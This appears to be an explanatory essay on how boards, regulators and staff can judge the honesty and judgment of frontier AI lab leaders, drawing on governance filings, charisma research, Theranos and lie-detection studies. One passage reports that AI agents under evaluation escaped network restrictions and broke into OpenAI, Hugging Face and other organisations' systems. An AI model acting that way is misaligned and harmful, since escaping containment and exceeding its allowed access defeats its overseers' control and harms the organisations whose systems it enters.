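# Assessing the honesty and judgment of people who control frontier AI development

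## Who controls frontier AI and what it means to assess them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta are the best-known examples. At each company, a few chief executives, founders or controlling shareholders, called lab leaders here, decide when to train its most capable systems, how to test them and when to release them. They also supply much of what everyone else knows about the risks. Assessing a lab leader means asking whether they tell the truth and whether they weigh evidence and risk well.

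A California court faced a version of this question when Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued its chief executive, Sam Altman, over its change from a nonprofit into a business. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reports that no decisive document had emerged after two weeks of testimony, and that the judge said the trial came down to whom the jurors would believe. Boards, regulators and employees usually have less to go on than those jurors, who heard sworn witnesses cross-examined.

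### Who holds the power

Musk's control of xAI is the simplest to describe. The rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI and then listed on the stock market in June 2026. Musk is SpaceX's founder, chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. According to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, each Class A share carries one vote, each Class B share carries ten, and Class B holders elect a majority of the board. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk controls the Class B shares, and that only a vote of those shares can remove him as chief executive, as chairman or from the board. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) put his share of the votes at 85.1% before the listing, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put it at 84% in November.

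Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta is similar. Meta (2026) lists him as founder, chairman and chief executive. In *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a proposal on the website of the investor network PRI, shareholders who want equal voting rights put his share of the votes above 61%.

Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind but has no controlling vote, because it belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is above him, as are Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together control 52% of the votes according to PRI's parallel proposal, *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) includes Pichai, Page and Brin in its slate of directors.

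Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. Dario Amodei is chief executive, and Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share, which belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects and removes a majority of the directors. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that new stock cannot dilute the founders' share. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote the share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. The share lapses once the company that owns it has included fewer than three founders for 90 days. In October 2026, four of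 the trust's five seats were filled, one of them by Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve.

On paper, then, the trust could install directors who would dismiss Dario Amodei. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) doubted that this power matters much while the founders stay, because the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The structure is now in force because Anthropic's shares began trading in November, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

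Altman's power at OpenAI comes mainly from his position as chief executive, which the board can take away, as it did for five days in November 2023. The OpenAI Foundation, the original nonprofit, controls the business under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) objects that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the business, which makes them responsible for both the charitable mission and investors' returns. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, had joined OpenAI's boards in July, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026).

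### What outsiders take on trust

Safety reviews are the clearest example of the limits on what outsiders can see. At OpenAI, a board committee led by Kolter has the final say on releases, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026, in Ukrainian). Outsiders can see that a model was released and read what the company chooses to publish about its tests, but they don't learn what the committee asked or whether any member objected.

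They also depend on the companies to learn what has gone wrong. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating got past network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations, using its own criteria, and counted three incidents, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

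Promises about future conduct are even harder to check. In September 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly, and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI, and Musk and Hassabis said they agreed with the general direction. Evaluators with this access would make the first two kinds of claim easier to verify, but they could not establish whether a leader would hold back a model while a rival kept going. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's filing as an admission that it would not slow down alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that at most laboratories today, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

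### Honesty and judgment

Honesty means not stating what one believes to be false, and not creating false beliefs by leaving things out or by telling different people different things. Judgment is the ability to weigh evidence and risk well when deciding under uncertainty. A person can have one without the other.

Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund, lost more than four billion dollars within a few months in 1998. Its partners had invested much of their own wealth in the fund, which is good evidence that they believed in their risk models. Their bad judgment is enough to explain the loss, without any dishonesty. Oliver Schmidt, a manager at Volkswagen, failed in honesty instead. In 2015 Schmidt learned that software in the company's diesel cars hid their true emissions during official tests. Schmidt understood the evidence but helped conceal it from American regulators, and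 admitted this in a guilty plea two years later.

Dishonesty and poor judgment can look identical from outside. Suppose a company sees a warning sign in May and reports it in July. Its managers may have misread the sign, or they may have read it correctly and kept quiet, and the public record up to July would be the same. The difference greatly affects what an assessor should do next. If a leader is honest but has poor judgment, their statements are still good evidence of what they believe, so a board can challenge their reasoning and bring in better advisers. If a leader is dishonest, their statements lose most of their value as evidence, and the board needs information that the leader does not control.

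A false forecast doesn't prove dishonesty. A leader who says in good faith that a model is safe, and turns out to be wrong, has made an error of judgment. Showing that the leader lied requires evidence that they didn't believe the statement when they made it.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Management researchers have a standard vocabulary for trustworthiness. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. It divides trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the trusting person, apart from any personal gain. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. In this scheme, judgment is part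 of ability and honesty is part of integrity.

In the model, ability, benevolence and integrity are all perceptions. People judge someone on these three qualities, weigh the resulting trust against the risk, and decide whether to rely on that person. They then revise their judgment based on the outcome. The model explains why people trust someone, but it does not establish that they are right to, since a board that has been misled may rate a leader highly on all three.

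Ability is the easiest of the three to observe, though only in areas where a leader has had a chance to use it. Raising billions of dollars and training excellent models demonstrates skill at those tasks. It is little evidence of how the same person weighs the risk of a rare catastrophe, since nobody gets repeated practice at that. Integrity is partly observable, because an assessor can compare a leader's conduct with their principles, provided that the leader stated them in advance and precisely enough for a violation to be identifiable.

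Benevolence is the hardest to assess, because what is good for the public is so often good for the leader too. Choices that require the leader to give something up are more informative. For example, Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity in the company, and Zuckerberg pledged in 2015 to give away 99% of the Facebook shares then in his family's hands. Such pledges are some evidence about attitudes to money, but much weaker evidence about attitudes to power. Lichtenberg pointed out that the Class F share lets Anthropic's founders keep their say even after giving away 98% of their stock. Zuckerberg still has a majority of Meta's votes.

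Proposals for verifying the conduct of AI companies tend not to assess the motives and integrity of the people who control them. In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) accept that trust in people depends on these qualities as well as on competence. But they place motives mostly outside the scope of their proposals and recommend ways to check what a developer did, such as outside audits, records that auditors can follow and the sharing of incidents.

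Mayer, Davis and Schoorman argue that under strict controls, good conduct may be only a response to the controls, so an observer learns less from it about the person. People who would rather constrain leaders than judge them therefore have to accept knowing less about them.

### Board, regulator and staff

Three groups are in a position to make the assessment. The first is the board of directors, which sees what management shows it and whatever else its members think to demand. A board can question the chief executive, commission an inquiry and usually dismiss the chief executive. Musk and Zuckerberg are exceptions, because Musk elects the directors who would have to judge him and Zuckerberg has the votes to do the same. Directors also have their seats, their reputations and sometimes shares at stake. A director who suspects the chief executive must weigh the harm that a dismissal would do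 to the company the board exists to protect.

Regulators with the legal power to compel documents and testimony can obtain information a company would rather withhold. The attorneys general of California and Delaware used their authority over charities to extract conditions from OpenAI when it restructured. Bank supervisors in Britain and the European Union also have power over individuals. They can reject a proposed chief executive after a fit-and-proper test, which assesses the candidate's honesty and competence. In AI, even a supervisor with the lesser power to stop a system is still a proposal by Rosenbacke and colleagues, who also note that governments depend on the companies they regulate for some of their own operations. A regulator who wrongly clears a leader will be blamed after a disaster, and one who bars an honest leader can expect a lawsuit and an accusation of political interference.

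Employees see the most of a leader's daily conduct, though each sees only part of it, and they can tell whether a public statement about a model matches the work. They can object, refuse an assignment, resign or go public, but they risk losing salary, unvested shares and future employment. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work, stayed and said publicly that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Both men criticised how companies handle risk. Neither statement, as Rosenbacke and colleagues report it, accuses a particular leader of lying, so neither should count as evidence of dishonesty.

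### What a screening test can establish

Whichever group does the assessing, its method works like a medical screening test, flagging some people as dishonest and clearing the rest. Three quantities determine how likely a flagged person is to be dishonest.

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of people in the group who are dishonest, before anyone applies the test.
- *s*, the sensitivity, is the share of dishonest people whom the test flags.
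- *c*, the specificity, is the share of honest people whom the test clears.

Take a group of *N* people. The dishonest ones number *Np*, and the test flags *Nps* of them. The honest ones number *N*(1 − *p*), and the test wrongly flags *N*(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) of those, who are its false positives. Divide the dishonest people with a flag by everyone with a flag, and *N* cancels:

Probability that a flagged person is dishonest = *p·s* / (*p·s* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

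A flagged person is more likely to be dishonest than honest only if *s*/(1 − *c*) is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*. When dishonesty is rare, the second ratio is large. Sensitivity (*s*) cannot exceed 1, so raising it may not be enough to make the first ratio larger than the second, and the test must very rarely flag honest people. If *s* equals 1 − *c*, the test flags honest and dishonest people at the same rate, so the formula returns *p* and the assessor learns nothing from the result.

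A board that is about to appoint someone needs to know the probability that a person the test has cleared is dishonest, which is *p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*c*). A second test helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. For example, a leader may pass both an interview and a speech analysis because they talk well.

The formula also treats dishonesty as a fixed trait that a person either has or lacks. But a person may be truthful about money and evasive about safety, so *p* has no meaning until an assessor decides what kind of dishonesty the test is meant to find, and how much of it.

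### Fewer than ten people

Nine people control frontier AI development: Altman, Dario and Daniela Amodei, Hassabis, Pichai, Page, Brin, Musk and Zuckerberg. (Anthropic's five other co-founders take part in a joint vote.) No one can reliably measure *p*, *s* or *c* in a group this small.

Even if all nine were honest and known to be so, a test that wrongly accuses 28% of honest people would clear them all about one time in twenty (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). By the usual statistical standard, then, a perfect score could not rule out a false-positive rate that high. Sensitivity would be even harder to estimate, because with one dishonest person in the group, the measured value could only be zero or one.

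Researchers who study ordinary chief executives can compare many companies and treat a restatement (a company's later correction of its published accounts) as a rough sign that earlier statements were false. Nothing comparable exists for statements about the safety of an AI model. The accuracy figures for any method therefore come from other people in other situations, and anyone who applies the method to a lab leader assumes that the leader resembles those people in the ways that affect the method's accuracy.

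## How charisma affects the way leaders are judged

The simplest way to assess a leader is to form an impression by meeting them or watching them speak. Charisma, the influence a leader gains through values, symbols and emotion rather than rewards or formal authority, shapes that impression. It would be evidence of honesty or good judgment if it correlated with them, but even if it doesn't, it can distort how an assessor interprets everything else about the leader.

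### From a gift to a set of signals

In the early twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber took the word "charisma" from religious writing. He used it for an extraordinary power that followers see in a leader, usually in times of distress, and contrasted it with the rule-bound authority of a bureaucracy. He did not specify what the power consisted of. In 1977 the management scholar Robert House published the first psychological theory of charismatic leadership and applied the term to any leader who had certain effects on followers. Bernard Bass, another management scholar, built on House's work in 1985. His Multifactor Leadership Questionnaire, in which colleagues rate a leader on items such as "Displays a sense of power and confidence", became the standard instrument.

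Antonakis, Bastardoz and colleagues (2016), in *Charisma*, objected that this tradition defines and measures charisma by its results. If charismatic leaders are defined as people who inspire others, a study that finds they inspire others has found nothing new. Ratings from the questionnaire can also be influenced by the results they are used to explain. Suppose a company prospers because its market is growing. Its chief executive becomes more confident, colleagues who know the results rate the executive as powerful and inspiring, and a researcher who compares ratings with profits concludes that charisma raises profits, when market growth raised both. In reviewing the field, Antonakis and colleagues kept 112 quantitative articles and excluded another 98 for this kind of error.

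Antonakis and colleagues proposed defining charisma as "values-based, symbolic, and emotion-laden leader signaling". This definition covers only what the leader does, so a researcher can count the signals in a speech without knowing how the company fared. A person can be charismatic in this sense and influence nobody. Antonakis and colleagues do not assume that the signals accurately reflect a leader's competence or morals. They do expect able people to find the signals easier to produce, and leaders who say one thing and do another to lose credibility in the long run. But that loss of credibility depends on followers seeing what the leader does, and much of what a frontier developer does about safety is out of sight.

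### Credit for results the leader did not cause

The organisational researcher James Meindl used the phrase "romance of leadership" for people's habit of explaining an organisation's results by its leader. In an experiment he published with Sanford Ehrlich in 1987, participants read identical performance figures for a company, and rated the performance more highly if they read that its leadership was the cause. *When does charisma matter for top-level leaders?* (Jacquart and Antonakis, 2015) cites an example from the American oil industry, where companies paid their chief executives more when profits rose, even though the profits depended on the oil price, which the executives did not control. Lee Iacocca won similar credit for rescuing the carmaker Chrysler. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Cult of the Charismatic CEO*, most people forgot that the company had also received a federally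 guaranteed loan and union concessions.

Lab leaders are likely to benefit from the same habit. The leading developers have all improved their models rapidly over the same years, which suggests that much of the progress comes from shared causes, such as better chips and published research. A leader in charge during that time may have contributed a great deal or very little.

Success also makes leaders look more charismatic. In *Does CEO charisma matter?*, Agle, Nagarajan and colleagues (2006) compared 770 surveys of top managers about the chief executives of 128 large American companies with accounting and stock market data. Managers gave higher charisma ratings to chief executives whose companies had already performed well. Higher ratings did not predict better performance afterwards, even in uncertain business environments. Antonakis and colleagues accept this kind of use of a questionnaire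 because the rating is the thing being explained.

In an earlier study, *CEO Charisma, Compensation, and Firm Performance*, Henry Tosi and colleagues (2004) found that more charismatic chief executives had larger pay packages, and that charisma went with higher shareholder returns only when the environment was uncertain. They did not control for the company's previous performance, so a run of good years could have produced both the pay and the reputation for charisma. Fanelli, Misangyi and Tosi (2009), who had all worked on that study, later called the evidence on charisma and company performance equivocal.

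There is better evidence that charisma attracts money. Flynn and Staw (2004), in *Lend Me Your Wallets*, found that shares in companies with charismatic leaders rose more than shares in comparable companies, even after controlling for corporate performance. Investors might have noticed strengths that did not show up in the accounts. But Flynn and Staw also ran an experiment, in which appeals from a charismatic leader led participants to invest more, especially when the company's recovery looked most difficult. Because frontier AI models are so expensive to train, a persuasive leader who raises more money can build a better model, which observers then take as proof of the leader's ability.

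Professional analysts may be susceptible to charisma too. Fanelli and colleagues studied new chief executives' letters to shareholders. According to a summary in strategy+business, analysts' earnings forecasts were wrong more often in the year after charismatic letters than in the year before the new executive took over. The change of leader may explain some of that increase, since any new chief executive makes a company harder to predict.

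### When the record is unclear

Jacquart and Antonakis argued that observers judge leaders partly by results and partly by how well they match the observers' image of a leader. That image should matter more when results are ambiguous than when they are clear, because observers then have little else to judge by.

They first tested this on the 24 American presidential elections from 1916 to 2008. Coders counted nine rhetorical tactics in the candidates' acceptance speeches, and the researchers added the difference in scores to an established model that predicts elections from the economy and incumbency. The new model predicted the winner in 21 elections, compared with 17 for the original. Most of the improvement was in close races. The evidence is limited because 24 elections are few for a model with 11 predictors, and the average error in the predicted vote share barely fell, from 2.85 to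 2.76 percentage points.

Their second study is closer to a board's situation. They showed 717 Americans a four-minute television report about an invented company and asked them to vote, as if they were directors, on whether to keep its chief executive. In half the versions, the chief executive's statement contained six charismatic tactics, and the presenter and a former employee described them as charismatic. The other versions had a plain statement of the same length and plainer descriptions of the chief executive. The share price rose by 8%, fell by 8% or stayed almost flat, and analysts advised viewers to buy, sell or hold accordingly. The table gives the probability that a participant would vote to keep the chief executive.

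| Company's performance | Uncharismatic | Charismatic | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 16% | 53% | 37 |
| Unclear | 24% | 74% | 50 |
| Good | 70% | 96% | 26 |

Charisma mattered most when performance was unclear, as Jacquart and Antonakis had predicted. They had also expected it to make no difference when performance was clear, but it did. Even when the share price was falling and the advice was to sell, about half the participants voted to keep the charismatic executive. The participants were online volunteers with nothing at stake and four minutes of information, so the figures probably overstate the effect on real directors, who know more and answer to shareholders. But directors also rely on staged presentations and second-hand reports for some of what they know.

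A lab leader's record on catastrophic risk is an unclear signal. Revenue and model performance are clear ones, but the absence of a catastrophe so far is equally consistent with a careful leader and a lucky one. An assessor with no good measure of how a leader handles safety is therefore judging under the conditions in which charisma had its largest effect.

Liking can also make people check less. In a 2007 survey of 252 practising auditors, E. Michael Bamber and Venkataraman Iyer found that those who identified more strongly with a client were more willing to accept its position in an accounting dispute. More experienced auditors did so less often. Charismatic leaders produce something close to this identification in their followers, though these auditors were describing whole companies rather than a chief executive.

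### Charisma as a skill people can learn

The nine tactics that Jacquart and Antonakis counted are metaphors, stories, contrasts, three-part lists, rhetorical questions, expressions of moral conviction, statements of what the group feels, ambitious goals, and confidence that the group can reach them. Gestures, facial expression and tone of voice bring the total to twelve. In *Can Charisma Be Taught?* (2011), Antonakis, Fenley and Liechti tried to teach all twelve.

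They first randomly assigned 34 middle managers at a large Swiss company to be trained either immediately or later. The training was a five-hour workshop followed by individual coaching. About ten colleagues, who didn't know they were part of an experiment, rated each manager before the workshop and again three months after it. After adjustment for other differences, the trained managers' final ratings averaged 3.00 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the others' averaged 2.89. The difference was statistically significant but small, as one might expect when people rate a manager they already know.

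The effect on strangers was larger. In the second experiment, 41 business students gave a short speech defending an unpopular decision, took about 20 hours of training, and gave the speech again six weeks after the first filming, with the same clothes and main content. The share of the twelve tactics they used rose from 24% to 48%. A separate group of 135 students watched the recordings and rated speakers who used more tactics as more likeable, competent and trustworthy. The experiment had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Antonakis, Fenley and Liechti adjusted for this by measuring general communication skills, which had also improved even though they had not taught them. The adjustment reduced the estimated effect of training on tactic use by more than a third but did not remove it.

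A signal is good evidence of a quality only if people who lack the quality find it hard to imitate. Anyone who hopes to run a large company can easily spare twenty hours for lessons, and the training contained nothing that would make a person more honest. If honest and dishonest leaders can learn the tactics equally well, a leader's charisma isn't evidence of either honesty or dishonesty. This argument is based on how easily people learn the tactics, and it could be wrong, because nobody has measured whether honest and dishonest leaders differ in charisma.

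Expressions of moral conviction need particular care because they sound like direct evidence of good character. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Google DeepMind's is to build AI responsibly for humanity's benefit, and Anthropic's is to help the world get safely through the transition to transformative AI. Researchers who code speeches for charisma would score any of these as both a moral statement and an ambitious goal. A leader who repeats such a mission may believe in it, but an assessor can find that out only by looking at what the leader gives up for it.

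### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos, an American blood-testing company, in 2003 at 19. She promised to run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip, and by 2014 investors valued the company at about $9 billion. Its directors included two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, a former defence secretary, William Perry, two former senators, Sam Nunn and Bill Frist, and a retired general, James Mattis. Frist had been a surgeon, but the board had hardly anyone who knew how to judge a new blood test.

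In 2008 the board of Theranos nearly removed Elizabeth Holmes as chief executive. *Bad Blood* (2018), by John Carreyrou, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who later exposed the company, recounts that two senior employees warned a director that the revenue forecasts were unrealistic. The directors decided on that evidence to replace Holmes, and they called her in to tell her. Over about two hours she persuaded them to change their minds, and soon afterwards she dismissed the two employees.

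The later board did not find out which machines produced the results. Theranos's own device could perform only about a dozen of the more than 200 tests it offered, and staff ran the rest on other manufacturers' equipment, some of it modified. Directors could have asked for a list matching each test to a machine, or sent samples from the same patients to Theranos and to an established laboratory. When Google's venture capital arm considered investing, it sent an employee to a pharmacy to take the test. The pharmacy asked for more blood than the advertised drops, and the firm did not invest.

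Charisma was only part of the problem. From the end of 2013 Holmes held more than 99% of the votes, and Shultz later testified that the board never took a vote because there was no point. The directors could still have asked questions, or resigned. They also lent one another credibility, so an investor who saw Shultz and Kissinger on the board could easily assume that somebody had examined the technology.

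Former laboratory employees exposed Theranos. Tyler Shultz, George Shultz's grandson, saw the devices fail quality checks and told Holmes and his grandfather in 2014, but his grandfather believed Holmes. Adam Rosendorff, a former laboratory director, became a source for Carreyrou, whose first article appeared in October 2015. Erika Cheung, another former employee, wrote to the federal agency that regulates laboratories. Its inspectors found failings serious enough to endanger patients, and Theranos then voided two years of results from its device. Holmes denied intending to defraud investors, but a jury convicted her of doing so in 2022.

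Theranos is famous because it failed, so it is not evidence of how often charismatic founders are hiding something. It does show that distinguished people can spend years with a leader without learning a fact that a junior employee knew.

### What charisma is good for

Charismatic leaders can benefit both their companies and the public. In a field experiment in *Just Words?*, workers who heard a charismatic speech produced about 17% more than those who heard an ordinary one. In related laboratory experiments, such a speech raised contributions to a common fund by up to 19%, though the effect varied with the context. Each person gains by holding back while others pay into the fund, so people contribute more readily if they expect others to do so, and a leader's speech can create that expectation. The common fund result is more relevant to AI companies, because a leader who wanted to delay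 a profitable model for safety reasons would have to persuade staff and investors to accept a loss together. A leader who could not inspire them might fail even with excellent judgment.

Too much charisma may be a weakness. *The double-edged sword of leader charisma* (Vergauwe, Wille and colleagues, 2018) measured charisma as a group of personality traits, some of them close to narcissism. The research, also described in Harvard Business Review's *Too much charisma can make leaders look less effective* (2017), covered 800 business leaders and about 7,500 of their superiors, peers and subordinates. Colleagues rated more charismatic leaders as more effective, but only up to a point, after which their ratings fell. Very charismatic leaders did plenty of strategic work but too little operational work, while the least charismatic had the opposite problem. Among emotionally stable leaders, the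 decline began at a higher level of charisma. The ratings measure perceived effectiveness, not honesty, but they are a reason to ask who attends to the details of testing and security when a leader's strength is setting out a vision.

A leader without obvious charisma can still be dishonest. Bernard Madoff, who pleaded guilty in 2009 to running the largest known Ponzi scheme, was reserved, avoided publicity and sometimes turned investors away, which made them trust him more. Support from staff doesn't prove that a leader is honest or has good judgment either. Most of OpenAI's employees signed a petition for Altman's return in 2023, but they may have signed because they admired him, had a financial interest in his return or correctly judged that the board had made a mistake.

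### Reducing the effect

A board can read written evidence and record a provisional view of it before meeting the leader. Jacquart and Antonakis advise evaluators to get concrete information about competence. Their experiment gives this some support, since clear performance signals cut the effect of charisma from 50 percentage points to 37 or 26. But participants received the evidence and the impression of the leader together, so the experiment did not test whether the order matters. *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (2013), by Jason Dana, Robyn Dawes and Nathanial Peterson, comes closer to testing this. Participants predicted students' grades less accurately when they had interviewed the students than when they had only the students' academic records and background. Some interviewees secretly answered at random, and the interviewers still felt they had learned something.

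The best-supported practice here is to ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers by a fixed standard. Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) reviewed decades of hiring research and estimated that scores from these structured interviews correlate at 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones. These figures are for general performance in ordinary jobs, so they don't establish that a structured interview can detect a liar. A practised speaker will have an advantage in either format.

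Boards should agree on their criteria for judging a leader before they know whom those criteria favour. In a study by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005), many participants choosing a police chief redefined the important qualifications to suit a male applicant, but those who had committed to criteria in advance did not. Committing in advance has not been tested as a way to counter charisma. In 2008, Theranos's directors decided to remove Elizabeth Holmes, then changed their minds after a two-hour meeting with her. If they had set criteria in advance, they would have had to explain which of their reasons for removing her had changed.

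Using assessors who have never met the leader is reasonable, but there is little direct evidence that it works. The study of auditors suggests that distance from a client helps, but it did not compare auditors who had met the chief executive with those who had not. Complete distance is impossible with lab leaders, because almost everyone qualified to assess Musk or Altman has heard them speak, and removing the name from a file would not disguise either man. A board can still have people who have no contact with the leader check particular claims, such as a claim that staff ran a promised safety test on the version of the model that the company released. They would report in writing before the directors discuss the matter with the leader.

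## Whether deception can be detected from what executives say

A leader can learn to seem trustworthy, but lying may still show in their manner, words or voice. Psychologists have looked for such signs for more than fifty years, mostly in volunteers told to lie. More recently, accounting researchers have looked for them in earnings calls, where executives discuss quarterly results with investors and analysts.

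### Unaided judgment

In a typical lie-detection experiment, some participants lie and others tell the truth, and strangers with no equipment or training judge whether each statement is true. Usually half the statements are lies, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Bond and DePaulo combined 206 reports of such experiments, with 24,483 judges in all. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time. They correctly identified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies.

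Police officers, auditors, job interviewers and other supposed experts did no better than other people at judging the same statements. A few studies reported accuracy of about 70%, but Bond and DePaulo thought chance was the most likely explanation because those studies used few statements. Judges who saw a speaker without hearing anything were right 50.5% of the time, so watching someone's face and hands is close to useless.

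Several of the results are discouraging for a board. Lies were harder to detect when the liar had time to prepare, as a chief executive usually does. People also rated someone as more truthful when talking to that person than when only watching. Speakers with a strong motive to be believed looked less honest on video whether or not they were lying, so an honest leader fighting to keep their job may look dishonest.

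People might fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because there are few signs to see. Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond tested both explanations in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011). They found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent, which helps liars who seem capable. But people fail mainly because liars and truth-tellers behave so similarly. An earlier review of 158 possible signs of lying had found that most were unrelated to lying and the rest were generally weak. Hartwig and Bond concluded that an interviewer gains more by making liars behave differently from truth-tellers than by learning what to look for.

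Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, argues in *Duped* that people believe what they hear unless something prompts them to doubt it. His "truth-default theory" treats this as a sensible habit, because a few prolific liars tell most of the lies, so a person who believes everyone is usually right. Levine attributes the persistent 54% accuracy rate partly to a few liars who give themselves away and partly to demeanour, because some people look honest even when they lie and others look shifty when they are telling the truth.

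Believing people by default works well across many conversations but badly for judging one powerful person. A director who believes every chief executive will judge most of them correctly but miss every one who lies. In 2002 Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues asked students how they had discovered a recent lie, and hardly any had relied only on how the liar behaved at the time. Most had learned the truth from other people, physical evidence or a confession, often much later.

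### Questioning someone who doesn't know what you know

An interviewer who already has some evidence can use it to make liars and truth-tellers behave differently. The technique, called strategic use of evidence, has four steps:

1. Before the interview, the interviewer picks out the facts that a guilty person would want to hide.
2. The interviewer asks for a full account and mentions none of those facts.
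3. Specific questions follow about the matters the evidence covers, still without revealing it. If a witness saw the suspect's car near the scene, the interviewer asks whether the suspect has a car, what it looks like and where it was that day.
4. Only then does the interviewer produce the evidence and ask the suspect to explain any contradiction.

Innocent people tend to mention incriminating facts because they expect the truth to protect them, while guilty people tend to leave those facts out and may deny them when asked. If the interviewer reveals the evidence at the start, a guilty person can build a story around it.

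Hartwig and colleagues tested the technique in 2006 with 82 police trainees, each of whom questioned one mock suspect. Some suspects had committed a staged crime and others had not, but the case file contained evidence against all of them. Half the trainees first had about three hours of training in the technique. The trained group judged 85.4% of their suspects correctly, compared with 56.1% for the untrained group, and were about equally accurate with liars and truth-tellers. In a separate experiment by Hartwig, criminal investigators with an average of 22 years in the police questioned suspects however they liked and were right 57% of the time.

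The 85.4% comes from only 41 interviews, so the true accuracy could plausibly be between about 72% and 93%. Later research supports the method but not necessarily a figure that high. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often when interviewers revealed it late or gradually than early. It also found signs that small studies had exaggerated some of the effects, and urged "considerable caution" about the size of the effects.

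In one experiment, five trained police officers interviewed people who had played either a terrorist or a builder in a computer game. When the officers disclosed the evidence only at the end, they correctly identified 54% of the liars and 42% of the truth-tellers, no better than guessing. When they disclosed it gradually, they identified 67% and 74%. *Disclosing Evidence in Investigative Interviews* (2025), a briefing for police, advises trainers to teach officers to adapt the method rather than follow a fixed protocol, because real interviews are less predictable than laboratory ones.

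A board could use the technique. Suppose a director has a log showing that staff ran a safety test on an earlier version of a model, not the one the company released. The director asks the chief executive to describe the testing, then asks which version staff tested, and only then produces the log. If the chief executive said that staff tested the released version, the board has a specific contradiction that even directors who weren't in the room can examine.

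A contradiction between an executive's statement and the evidence would not prove that the executive lied. Mock suspects know exactly what they did an hour ago, whereas a chief executive may be describing work that other people did months ago, relying on an inaccurate summary. Honest executives will therefore contradict the evidence more often than innocent mock suspects do, so the method will produce more false positives than it did in the laboratory.

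The board also needs evidence that the leader doesn't know it has, which is difficult when the leader's own staff prepare the board's papers. Even the lawyers who cross-examined Altman and Musk in 2026 could make only limited use of surprise, because each side in an American civil case normally sees the other's documents before trial. Some lawyers object that withholding evidence from a suspect is unfair because it prevents the suspect's lawyer from giving proper advice. A board can answer much of that objection by showing the leader all the evidence before it decides and allowing time for a written reply.

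### Words on earnings calls

To study lying by real executives, researchers need cases in which they know, or can reasonably assume, that an executive lied. Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012), in *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, used accounting restatements to identify such cases. They labelled what executives said on a quarter's conference call as deceptive if the company later made a serious correction to its accounts for that quarter, and as truthful otherwise.

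The study used 29,663 transcripts of calls by American companies between September 2003 and May 2007. Extracting everything that each chief executive and chief financial officer said on a call produced 17,150 samples of speech for chief executives and 16,032 for chief financial officers. The study used four definitions of a serious restatement. The loosest included any restatement accompanied by a sign of trouble, such as a late filing or a change of auditor. The strictest required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, to have taken enforcement action over fraud or a material misstatement.

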